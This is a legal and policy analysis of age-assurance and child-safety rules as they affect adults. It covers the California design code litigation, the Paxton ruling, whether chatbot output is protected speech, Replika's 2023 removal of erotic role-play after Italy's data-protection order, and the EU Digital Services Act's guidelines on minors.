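Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal district court in San Jose blocked the whole Act in September 2023. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* was temporary and rested on a finding that NetChoice was likely to win. She objected to both options the Act gave companies. Estimating users' ages, she reasoned, would lead companies to collect more personal information, which undermined the Act's purpose. Giving everyone the children's protections would keep adults from seeing the content that was kept from children, which she concluded was impermissible, citing *Butler*.

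Freeman's second objection is convincing only if the protections hide content. Parts of the Act could have led sites to do that, because they required businesses to assess children's exposure to harmful material and plan to reduce it. But an adult whose profile is private by default can still read everything on the site. *Butler* concerned a law that took a book off the market, and Freeman extended it to a set of protections that were partly privacy settings.

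The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In an earlier *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) upheld the block on the risk assessments but lifted most of the block on the law's other provisions. The assessments required companies to give opinions about harmful content and then act on them, which raised the same free speech problem for every covered business. The other provisions needed closer study under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the Supreme Court had just decided. *Moody* requires anyone who challenges a law on its face, rather than as it applies to particular companies, to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the result and noted that privacy rules unrelated to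 content often pass constitutional review.

Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, in *Netchoice v. AG California*. She now reasoned that nobody could tell whether a service was likely to attract children without looking at its content, so every duty in the Act depended on content and had to survive strict scrutiny. She found the age estimation duty failed because it would make companies collect private information, and California had not shown that this would advance children's privacy.

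### What Paxton changed

Three months later, the Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The case concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or data such as transaction records. An adult-industry trade association argued that the requirement burdened adults' access to lawful speech and therefore had to meet strict scrutiny.

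The Court upheld the law by six votes to three, applying intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not use the least restrictive method. Justice Clarence Thomas began with *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which allowed states to ban the sale to minors of sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to it. He reasoned that the power to keep minors from such material includes the power to require proof of age. Because adults can still see the material after a check, he considered the burden on them incidental. He distinguished *Reno* because the law in that case operated as a ban on adults' speech and the internet was far less developed at the time.

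Justice Elena Kagan's dissent argued that the Texas law burdened adults because of the content they wanted to see. Earlier cases had applied strict scrutiny to such burdens. She thought Texas might still win under that test, but wanted the state to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. She also stressed that visitors to a pornography site have particular reasons to fear revealing their identity.

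Thomas's argument is hard to apply to other content because it rests on the premise that minors have no right to see the material. *Brown* held that minors do have a right to violent games. They would also have a right to most political argument, health information and fiction, and probably to an affectionate but non-sexual conversation with a chatbot. A law that requires an age check before explicit sexual role-play is much closer to *Paxton* than one that requires a check before any chatbot may express fondness.

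Courts have not kept the ruling strictly within those bounds. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, treats the decision as a sign that age verification is spreading beyond pornography, and criticises the judges for relying on selective accounts of harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, however, wrote in August 2025 that Mississippi's social media law was probably unconstitutional, although he agreed to leave it in force while the case continued. It is therefore still contested whether *Paxton* supports age checks for general services.

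### The either-or duty survives for now

In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the California Act's age estimation duty. Smith found that the duty does not restrict content on its face. A business that does not want to estimate ages may still publish whatever it wants if it gives all users the children's privacy protections. He told the parties to consider how this "opt-out" affects any burden on speech. Freeman had treated this option as a constitutional defect in 2023, but it now counted in the Act's favour.

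Smith also rejected the assumption that companies must collect more data to estimate ages, because California had offered evidence of methods that require no additional data. NetChoice relied on *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court recognised a burden on adults who must verify their age to see certain material. Smith read the decision narrowly, saying it did not address age estimation that is not a condition of access. He also quoted the Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

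The court held that NetChoice had not proved its case on the existing record, but it did not find the duty constitutional. It also left open the meaning of "data management practices" in the duty, which ties the required certainty about age to the risks from those practices. Elsewhere in the Act, the phrase covers risks from harmful content. If it has the same meaning here, age estimation may depend on judgments about speech after all.

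NetChoice's challenge to the whole Act failed for a similar lack of evidence. California pointed out that children can use ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, and that a company can count its young users without judging what it publishes. Smith ruled that a single indicator, such as the age of the audience, is enough to bring a business under the Act. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content, but it also had to consider the other businesses the Act covers. It could still challenge the Act on behalf of particular members, for whom the evidence would be easier to assemble.

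The court continued to block the ban on dark patterns and four restrictions on the use of children's data because their wording was too vague. The Act does not explain what is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and Smith doubted that companies could tell whether this included lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. "Best interests of children" was no clearer, because a platform would have to apply it in advance to millions of children, while family courts apply a similar phrase to one child whose circumstances they know.

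NetChoice calls the outcome a major victory, counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, and considers the sixth to be "hanging by a thread". Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), who filed a brief for the Act on behalf of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, sees grounds for optimism among supporters of such laws in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. NetChoice is right that much of the substance is missing, and *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, agrees. But the provision that survived matters most for adults' defaults.

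Many of the remaining provisions took effect in early April 2026. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists age estimation, high-privacy defaults, notices that children can understand, signals when someone is tracking a child, and tools for exercising privacy rights. The case went back to Freeman's court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the litigation and might do so again if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

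For now, the partial block weakens the protection for children, but it also makes it cheaper for companies to extend the remaining protections to adults. A company that does so no longer has to give up default profiling for everyone, which would have threatened its income from personalised advertising.

### Is there a way to protect minors without burdening adults?

The cases seem to leave lawmakers with no good option. A child protection that covers everyone may deny adults access to lawful speech, while one that covers only minors requires someone to find out who the adults are, which reduces their privacy and anonymity. NetChoice makes both arguments against the California Act. The seriousness of the dilemma depends on what the law restricts.

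| What the law restricts | If it covers everyone | If adults can pass an age check |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material that is obscene for minors | Unconstitutional under *Butler* and *Reno* | Allowed by *Paxton* |
| Most other lawful content | Unconstitutional on the same principle | Doubtful under *Brown*, though the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio |
| Privacy settings and use of data | The Ninth Circuit saw no restriction on content on the face of the duty | NetChoice has not shown a violation |

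For most content, the state can't impose restrictions on adults and may not be able to impose them on minors either, so a more accurate age check might not make them constitutional. For sexual material, the state can use age checks, but adults lose some privacy. For settings, the state may be able to apply a rule either to everyone or only to minors, and a rule for everyone requires no age check.

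The loss of anonymity is the hardest burden to measure. The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous speech, including in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which concerned a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Trade groups challenging California's SB 976, a separate law on addictive social media feeds, warned that its age checks would effectively end anonymous speech on major platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. Judge Edward Davila found the argument about intensive checks compelling but premature, because the state had not yet written the rules for them. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit also found the challenge premature, partly because companies might verify ages in the background without asking users for anything.

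Age checks that run in the background let most adults avoid showing an identity document, but they rely on guesses from behaviour, which Lueks and colleagues rated as low in reliability. An adult mistaken for a minor must still supply evidence of age or accept the minor's version, which matters most if that version leaves out subjects the adult wants to discuss. Courts have looked more closely at how age checks affect adults in general than at how they affect adults misclassified as minors.

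### Chatbot output as speech

These protections apply to adult chatbot users only if the First Amendment covers chatbot output. If it does not, a state could order companies to make every chatbot suitable for children, and adults could not rely on *Butler* to object.

A federal court in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of using Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters. She sued the company behind the service, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive.

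In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Comparing chatbots with video games or social media did not settle the matter, because it depends on whether the output is expressive in a similar way. She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those based on defects in the product's design.

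The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest, because Conway did not decide that chatbot output is never speech. A ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, and no appeal court will review this one because the parties settled. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026. *Garcia* was also a claim for damages over a death, and a law that barred chatbots in advance from discussing certain subjects with anyone would raise the *Butler* problem more directly.

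In August 2026 Judge Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* rejected requests by Meta, TikTok and Google to block three provisions of SB 976. He held that the systems that rank posts in a personalised feed carry no message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026). That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot's reply, because the reply consists of sentences that a reader can understand, agree with or dispute.

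Companies could strengthen the argument by citing their model specifications. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expressive when the platform was applying its own content standards. A model specification also records human decisions about what a system should say and refuse to say, which is the kind of link to human expression that Conway found missing. But no employee chooses the words of a particular reply. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision about content to an AI model. If a specification mainly tells a model to follow users' wishes, the output would also more closely resemble Davila's feeds.

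Users may have speech interests at stake even if the company does not. An adult who asks a chatbot about sex, drugs or suicide in literature is seeking information, and the law has long protected readers as well as writers. This is probably the stronger ground for applying *Butler* to chatbots, because a court wouldn't have to decide whether a model can speak.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged the 2026 state chatbot laws in court. The nearest case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported in September that a federal judge had refused to do so, finding that the balance of harms weighed heavily in the state's favour. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) had criticised the law as too broad, while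 accepting that people might reasonably dislike such apps. The case tests a state's power over what an AI system may generate, but not a rule that depends on the user's age.

More challenges are plausible. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reported that California adopted more than a dozen child safety bills in September 2026, including one requiring AI companies to have safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm. In October, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'* (Bilyk, 2026) reported a free speech suit against the state's social media warning requirement. So far, though, chatbot companies have mostly been defendants. Kentucky, for example, has sued Character.AI, alleging that its app exposes children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse.

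### Writing a code that can lose in parts

Drafters have responded to *NetChoice v. Bonta* by writing bills that don't regulate content and whose provisions can each stand alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California's Act in court, published a model design code for other states in 2026. Most of the model code's sections can be removed without affecting the rest.

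A court that strikes down one provision must decide whether the others can survive without it. In California, the question is partly whether the legislature would have preferred the remaining law to no law at all. Blocking the risk assessment requirement also blocked a linked provision that gave companies 90 days to correct a violation. Judge Freeman concluded that lawmakers might not have passed the Act without that grace period, so the whole Act could not stand. The Ninth Circuit found too little evidence for that conclusion. EPIC's model includes a severability clause, which states that the legislature would have passed the rest anyway. California courts treat such a clause as strong but not conclusive evidence.

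The model also replaces much of the problematic language. It requires companies to assess whether design features cause compulsive use, and expressly excludes posts, videos and other media from that assessment. It defines compulsive use as a repetitive pattern that a person finds hard to stop and that materially disrupts activities such as sleeping, eating or learning. This is more precise than "material detriment", though challengers could still ask how much lost sleep is material. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could fix its Act by deleting the vague terms, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid them.

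For adults, the model's most important feature is that its restrictions apply to every user by default. A covered service may not use infinite scroll, most autoplay, or feeds based on tracking a person's behaviour unless the user asks for the feature and the company establishes that the user is not a minor. The same two conditions apply to sending notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. A service is covered if at least 2% of its audience are minors. On a service with a million users in the state, 20,000 minors would be enough to change the defaults for 980,000 adults.

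EPIC's model goes further than California's either-or duty, which lets a company leave adults' defaults alone if it estimates ages well enough. Under the model, even a known adult starts with the protective version of these features. But no one can be required to undergo age assurance merely to use a service, and the model does not prevent access to material posted by users. An adult can therefore read that material without an age check, but has to pass one to get an endless personalised feed.

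EPIC argues that such rules regulate how a product functions, not what it expresses. Davila's August ruling on personalised feeds supports this view, but a higher court could disagree. If it did, the restriction on feeds would be struck down, but the modular design is meant to keep the limits on notifications and data collection in force.

EPIC offers alternative wording for states that don't want age checks. It would require a company to refuse a high-risk feature only to users it knows are minors, or should know are minors from information it already has. Adults could then restore the feature by asking for it, without an age check, but so could a 15-year-old whom the company had no reason to suspect was a minor. The model also requires companies that do check ages to delete the evidence immediately after the decision and let users appeal.

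A code of this kind could change a chatbot's notifications, its use of personal data and features that reward users for constantly returning, but it would largely leave alone what the chatbot says. Drafting a law this way gives it the best chance in an American court, but also means that it doesn't cover much of what a model specification contains. A state that wants to change what a chatbot says needs a different kind of law, which is more likely to lose in court.

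## Replika in 2023: an Italian order about minors and the loss of erotic chat

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to minors. Within days, adults in the United States found that their chatbots refused erotic role-play. The order may have led the company to change how its chatbot talked to adults around the world, even though data protection law does not regulate what a chatbot says.

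Replika, an app run by the San Francisco company Luka, lets users create a virtual companion and choose whether it acts as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that the app had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the companion their romantic partner, and many used it for sexual conversation.

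### What the order required

Journalists had tested the app and reported that it gave minors unsuitable replies. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) confirmed that new users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app did not block users who said they were underage. Luka's terms at the time barred children under 13 and required parental permission for anyone under 18. The Garante also thought that an app promising to improve users' mood could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable people of any age.

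The Garante objected under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to explain their legal basis for using personal information. Luka's privacy policy did not do this, and Luka could not rely on a contract with its younger users because Italian law does not let minors enter into a contract of this kind. Because the app had no way to tell minors from adults, the Garante applied the order to everyone in Italy.

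The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy, so Italian adults lost the whole service. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play, and it did not apply to users in other countries.

### Removal and partial return

According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*, users began reporting the change shortly after the Garante's announcement. Their companions changed the subject or evaded flirtatious questions. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who considered himself married to his chatbot, told Tong that it had become "a shell of her former self". The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reported that some users found the new filter also interrupted affectionate conversations that were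 not sexual.

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the filters were "here to stay", according to Know Your Meme. She relented on 24 March. Anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version, Tong reported, but later customers could not. Kuyda promised them a separate app for romantic relationships.

This rule depended on when users had joined, not on their age. Someone who had signed up in January without an age check could qualify for the old version, but a 40-year-old who joined in March could not. The default for new adult customers therefore remained a companion that refused sexual conversation.

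### Did the order cause the removal?

Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards before anyone required them. She said Luka had been working on the filters long before the order. By her account, the company had considered limiting romantic conversation around 2018, but users persuaded it that such conversations helped with loneliness. Most of the dialogue had once been scripted, but by 2023 an AI model was generating 80 to 90% of it, and Kuyda said Luka did not see how to make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone.

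Luka had other reasons to act. Before the removal, users had complained about unwanted sexual advances from Replika, and Jezebel described a rise in one-star ratings for that reason. Investors may also have influenced the decision, though Kuyda denied it. Andrew Artz, a venture capitalist, told Tong that many leading funds avoid "vice" industries because they fear for their reputations.

On the other hand, Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this increased subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Luka had lured users with promises of sex, although the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures. If Rodichev is right, Luka had a strong reason to keep the feature, so it is less likely that its removal in the same days as the order was a coincidence.

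The order also created a risk beyond Italy, because the GDPR applies throughout the EU and other national authorities could have followed the Garante. Serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If all 250,000 subscribers had paid the annual price, Luka would have earned about $17.5 million a year from them. Many paid a higher monthly rate, so its real income was probably larger, but a maximum fine would still have seriously threatened the company.

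Luka's letters are the best evidence of a connection. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises one from 31 March 2023, in which Luka asked the authority to lift the block. Among the steps it listed with specific reference to the order, Luka said that it had restricted sexual conversations to users active on 1 February and made them unavailable to new ones. This is hard to reconcile with Kuyda's statement that the two had nothing to do with each other. But a company asking a regulator for leniency will mention any helpful change, whatever first prompted it, so the letter isn't proof. The cut-off date, one day before the order, could mean either that an update was already under way or that Luka chose the last day before the Garante acted.

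The order probably hastened the removal of erotic role-play or made it more drastic, but the evidence doesn't show that Luka would otherwise have kept it. The order's terms also can't explain why the change was worldwide. Luka had already shut out Italian users, so changing the chatbot for users in other countries did nothing to comply. It then restored the old version to existing customers abroad while the Italian case was still open, which suggests that it did not think European law required the removal there.

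Luka could also have taken the less sweeping option of keeping sexual conversation for subscribers and treating their payment cards as rough evidence of age. In June 2023 it proposed a check like this to the Garante for a paid "romantic" version in Italy. That version would have excluded sexual content even for adults, so Luka could evidently offer different conversations in different countries.

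### What the change did to users

The main study of the removal is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024). They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, used language models to classify each post by sentiment and emotion, and compared the posts from before and after 3 February.

| Measure | Before | After |
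|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Part of the rise in negative posts came from people posting four times as much, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, by 11 percentage points on average. That share fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points around the launch of another Replika feature in June 2023. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates therefore can't explain the increase, which lasted nearly a month.

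Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. They found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 connected it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. De Freitas and colleagues attribute such reactions to "identity discontinuity", a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. On this view, a user who loses erotic role-play may feel that they have lost a partner, not just an app feature.

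They tested the idea in an experiment with 320 users of AI companion apps, who imagined that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Some also read that the company would let them return to the old version. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
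| Companion cold and rejecting | 51 | 39 |

The chance to go back reduced mourning but left it well above the level for an unchanged companion. This suggests that Luka's reversal in March would have repaired only some of the damage. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the experiment can show that the described change caused the difference in ratings. But participants only imagined the change, and they imagined a companion that had turned cold in general, not one that refused to discuss sex.

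The Reddit data come from a real event but are weaker evidence of cause, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. The study also separates earlier from later posts at the day after the order, so the later posts may include anger about the Italian block as well as the filter. People who post in a Replika forum are likely to be unusually attached to the app. In a separate survey, 101 forum members said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. The study analysed posts by 3,784 people, about 0.2% of Replika's users.

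The study therefore shows that the removal distressed some users, and that a few wrote of serious mental health problems, but not how common such harm was. The researchers made no clinical diagnoses. They also couldn't tell which posters were adults and which were minors, because neither they nor Replika had checked ages. The study didn't measure any benefit to users who had disliked the sexual advances, or to minors who no longer received them.

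Later work suggests that Replika was not a special case. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief on Reddit rose immediately afterwards, and several rose more when a company had removed features that supported the relationship. Except where users lost their companion completely, the study included only changes that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, so its average probably overstates the distress that a typical update causes.

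### The fine and Replika's age checks

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its block if Luka met six conditions. The main ones concerning minors were an age gate on every registration page, a waiting period to stop rejected users from immediately entering another birth date, and a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language. Luka also had to plan a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Again, the Garante did not demand an end to sexual conversation between the chatbot and adults.

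The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka on 19 May 2025 in its press release *AI*. It found that on the day of the original order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages. Luka had told the authority that it already had an age gate by then. The Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka challenged the fine in court.

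Replika is now officially for adults only. Luka updated its terms five days after the 2023 order and by May was telling the Garante that the minimum age was 18. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, found the February 2023 terms still in force.

The age check, however, relied on users declaring their own age. In April 2025, more than two years after erotic role-play disappeared for adults, the Garante found that minors, whose access had prompted the order, could still easily get past the check. A child could register with a false birth date, later enter the real one in the profile, and keep the account. A user who had been rejected could get around the 24-hour waiting period with a private browser window and a different email address. The app asked users to confirm their age during a conversation only if they stated outright that they were under 18. The Garante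 gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults.

### The order against ChatGPT

The Garante issued a similar order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Among other objections, it said the service had no age check, although its terms excluded children under 13, and it questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training its models on personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante set conditions for restoring access, including an age gate and a plan for a stronger age check, and the service resumed on 28 April.

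Existing users in Italy then had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. New users there had to give a date of birth. OpenAI presented the age check as a measure for Italy, but users across the EU could fill in a form to object to the use of their personal data in training. OpenAI did not announce any change to what ChatGPT would say to adults, in Italy or elsewhere.

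The Garante asked both companies for similar measures to keep children out, but only Luka also removed a feature for adults worldwide, probably partly because the two companies sold different products. OpenAI's rules already restricted sexual content for everyone, as The Decoder noted of the earlier model GPT-3, so OpenAI had no comparable feature to remove. Luka had built part of its business on intimate conversation and did not know which of its users were adults.

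## The EU Digital Services Act and its 2025 guidelines on minors

Italy acted against Replika and ChatGPT under data protection law, but the EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has its own rule on minors, Article 28. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while national regulators supervise the rest. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

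### What Article 28 requires

Article 28(1) requires online platforms accessible to minors to give those users a high level of privacy, safety and security through measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". A platform that bans minors in its terms still has this duty if it does nothing effective to keep them out, as 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. The exemption therefore covers many of the small services that, based on the earlier cost comparison, would be most likely to give everyone the children's version.

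Paragraph 2 bans advertising based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. The ban applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, according to Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025). This standard is close to requiring actual knowledge.

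Under paragraph 3, complying with Article 28 does not require a platform to process additional personal data to work out whether a user is a minor. According to the Act's preamble, the advertising ban should not encourage platforms to collect users' ages before they can use the service. Paragraph 4 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on the general duty in paragraph 1.

The limit on data collection is hard to reconcile with protections that apply only to minors. Suppose a video platform has 10 million users, including 1 million minors, of whom 400,000 gave a false birth date and appear to be adults. The advertising ban protects the 600,000 who gave their real age and any others the platform has good reason to recognise as minors, but the general duty of protection covers all 1 million. Making every account private by default would protect the other 400,000 without collecting more data,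 but it would also change the default for 9 million adults.

The platform could instead predict ages from data it already holds. Whether this counts as processing "additional" data is debatable, because a prediction that someone is 14 is new personal data about them. The platform may also choose to check ages, since paragraph 3 only means that Article 28 does not force it to. Article 28 therefore favours settings that cover everyone but does not require them. It lacks the explicit choice in the UK Children's Code, and a platform could argue that changing 9 million adults' settings is disproportionate.

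### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 14 July 2025. They recommend different age assurance methods for different services (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025).

| Service or content | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Pornography and gambling | Age verification |
| Services for which national rules set a minimum age, such as some social media | Age verification |
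| Services whose own terms set a minimum age below 18 because of risks to minors | Age estimation |

According to *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*, an overview by the civil society project CADE, the guidelines class guessing a user's age from behaviour as age estimation, along with facial analysis. ChatGPT's age prediction would therefore count as estimation. The guidelines treat self-declaration as unreliable. They also ask platforms to let users appeal if the platform gets their age wrong, which matters most to adults classed as minors.

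Under the guidelines, any age-check method should be accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory. Existing tools may not meet all five conditions, since face scans were not accurate enough in the Australian trial and document checks are more intrusive.

For minors' accounts, the guidelines recommend:

- private profiles by default, hidden from people the minor has not accepted
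- autoplay, push notifications, read receipts and "streaks", which reward daily contact, turned off by default
- feeds that give more weight to what children say they want than to what they linger on
- a right to block or mute anyone, and no additions to group chats without the minor's consent
- no downloads or screenshots of minors' posts by other accounts

These recommendations let adults keep their own settings, but the last one would stop even adults who had proved their age from saving a teenager's post. Like YouTube's treatment of children's videos, this restriction depends on whose content it is, not who is viewing it. It removes much less than YouTube does, though, and its purpose is to protect minors from adults who might misuse their pictures.

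Stalla-Bourdillon, in *The Commission's approach to age assurance*, argues that the guidelines overstate how proportionate age checks are and miss an opportunity to explain what privacy-preserving design for all users would involve. This criticism is most persuasive for settings that adults could easily reverse, such as location sharing. It is less persuasive for pornography sites, which could protect every user by default only by removing the pornography.

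The Commission's summary mentions AI only once, in a recommendation to put "safeguards around AI chatbots integrated into online platforms". The guidelines advise platforms not to turn these chatbots on automatically for minors or entice minors to use them, and to warn minors that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person. This advice mostly concerns how minors come to use a chatbot, so it gives a company little help in deciding what to write in its model specification about romance or self-harm.

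The guidelines are voluntary, and following them does not guarantee that a platform complies with the law. But the Commission uses them to assess compliance with Article 28(1), and national regulators may do the same. A platform that ignores them has to persuade the Commission that its own measures protect minors well enough, or risk a fine. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, sees the Commission increasingly using the guidelines as a practical benchmark. She was writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the cases she lists support her view.

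### The age verification app

To make age checks less intrusive, the Commission has designed an app that proves a user is over 18 without revealing anything else about them, such as their name or date of birth. An issuer first confirms the user's age, for example from a national identity card, and provides a credential that the app stores on the phone. The app then uses this credential when a website requires proof of age. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), the Commission has said that people can use the app without anyone retaining their identity documents or biometric data.

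The Commission publishes the design of its age-verification app as a blueprint that governments and companies can use to build their own. The app is a stopgap until member states issue EU Digital Identity Wallets, which will hold official documents on a phone. The guidelines present the app and the wallets as the standard against which to compare other device-based checks.

In July 2025, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain became the first countries to join a pilot of the app, but it was still not generally available more than a year later. Drawing on Financial Times reporting, Urfi (2026) wrote on 25 November in the Hungarian article *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat* that the Commission was still developing the app and that this would take a long time.

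The delay also affects the guidelines. The law firm Freshfields noted that platforms may temporarily use estimation where the guidelines call for verification, if effective verification tools are not yet readily available. It understood from a Commission presentation in July 2025 that this exception would last up to 12 months. If that period began when the guidelines came out, it ended before the app was ready, and platforms must then rely on commercial age checks.

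A working app would let adults prove their age while giving up less privacy. Someone who refuses to send a passport to a vendor might accept a check that reveals only whether they are old enough. The app would not help adults who lack the necessary documents or a smartphone.

### Enforcement so far

The clearest early change came in the summer of 2023, before the Commission had opened any case about minors. As the Act began to apply to the largest platforms, TikTok and Snapchat ended most personalised advertising to users under 18 in Europe. Adults there continued to receive it, as one would expect, because the advertising ban requires no change for users the platform does not believe are minors.

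Enforcement of the general duty has taken longer. The European Commission's list of actions, updated on 6 November 2026, contains three fines under the Act, against X, Temu and AliExpress. The Commission has been investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and the pornography sites over the protection of minors, but the list contains no fines against them. In the table, "preliminary findings" are formal accusations to which the company can still reply.

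| Service | Latest steps | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Withdrew its rewards programme for everyone in the EU |
| TikTok | Preliminary findings, February, July and November 2026 | No final outcome |
| Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, April and July 2026 | No final outcome |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos | Preliminary findings, March 2026 | Offered commitments, which the Commission found insufficient |
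| Snapchat | Proceedings opened, March 2026 | No final outcome |

TikTok Lite is the only case in which a completed DSA action removed a feature for adults. In April 2024 TikTok introduced in France and Spain this version of its app, which let users earn points towards vouchers by watching and liking videos. TikTok said only adults could collect the rewards. The Commission feared the programme was addictive, particularly for children, and doubted TikTok's age checks would keep them out. TikTok suspended the programme within days and later promised not to bring it back in the EU.

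Adults therefore lost a feature partly because minors might have got access to it. The Commission's intervention clearly caused the withdrawal, and the commitment applied only in the EU. But the Commission relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of new features before launching them, rather than on Article 28, and its concern about addiction extended to adults.

The Commission's findings against TikTok in July 2026 concern only settings for minors. According to *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission objected that users aged 13 to 15 could "easily" switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. TikTok had already made younger teenagers' accounts private by default around the time of the UK code, so the Commission appears to want a default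 that teenagers can't easily undo. TikTok said it would review the findings and keep working with the Commission.

If private settings for minors have to be hard to change, platforms have less reason to give everyone the same settings, because adults who want public accounts would be stuck with them too. The more firmly the Commission insists on effective defaults for minors, the more reason a platform has to find out which users are adults.

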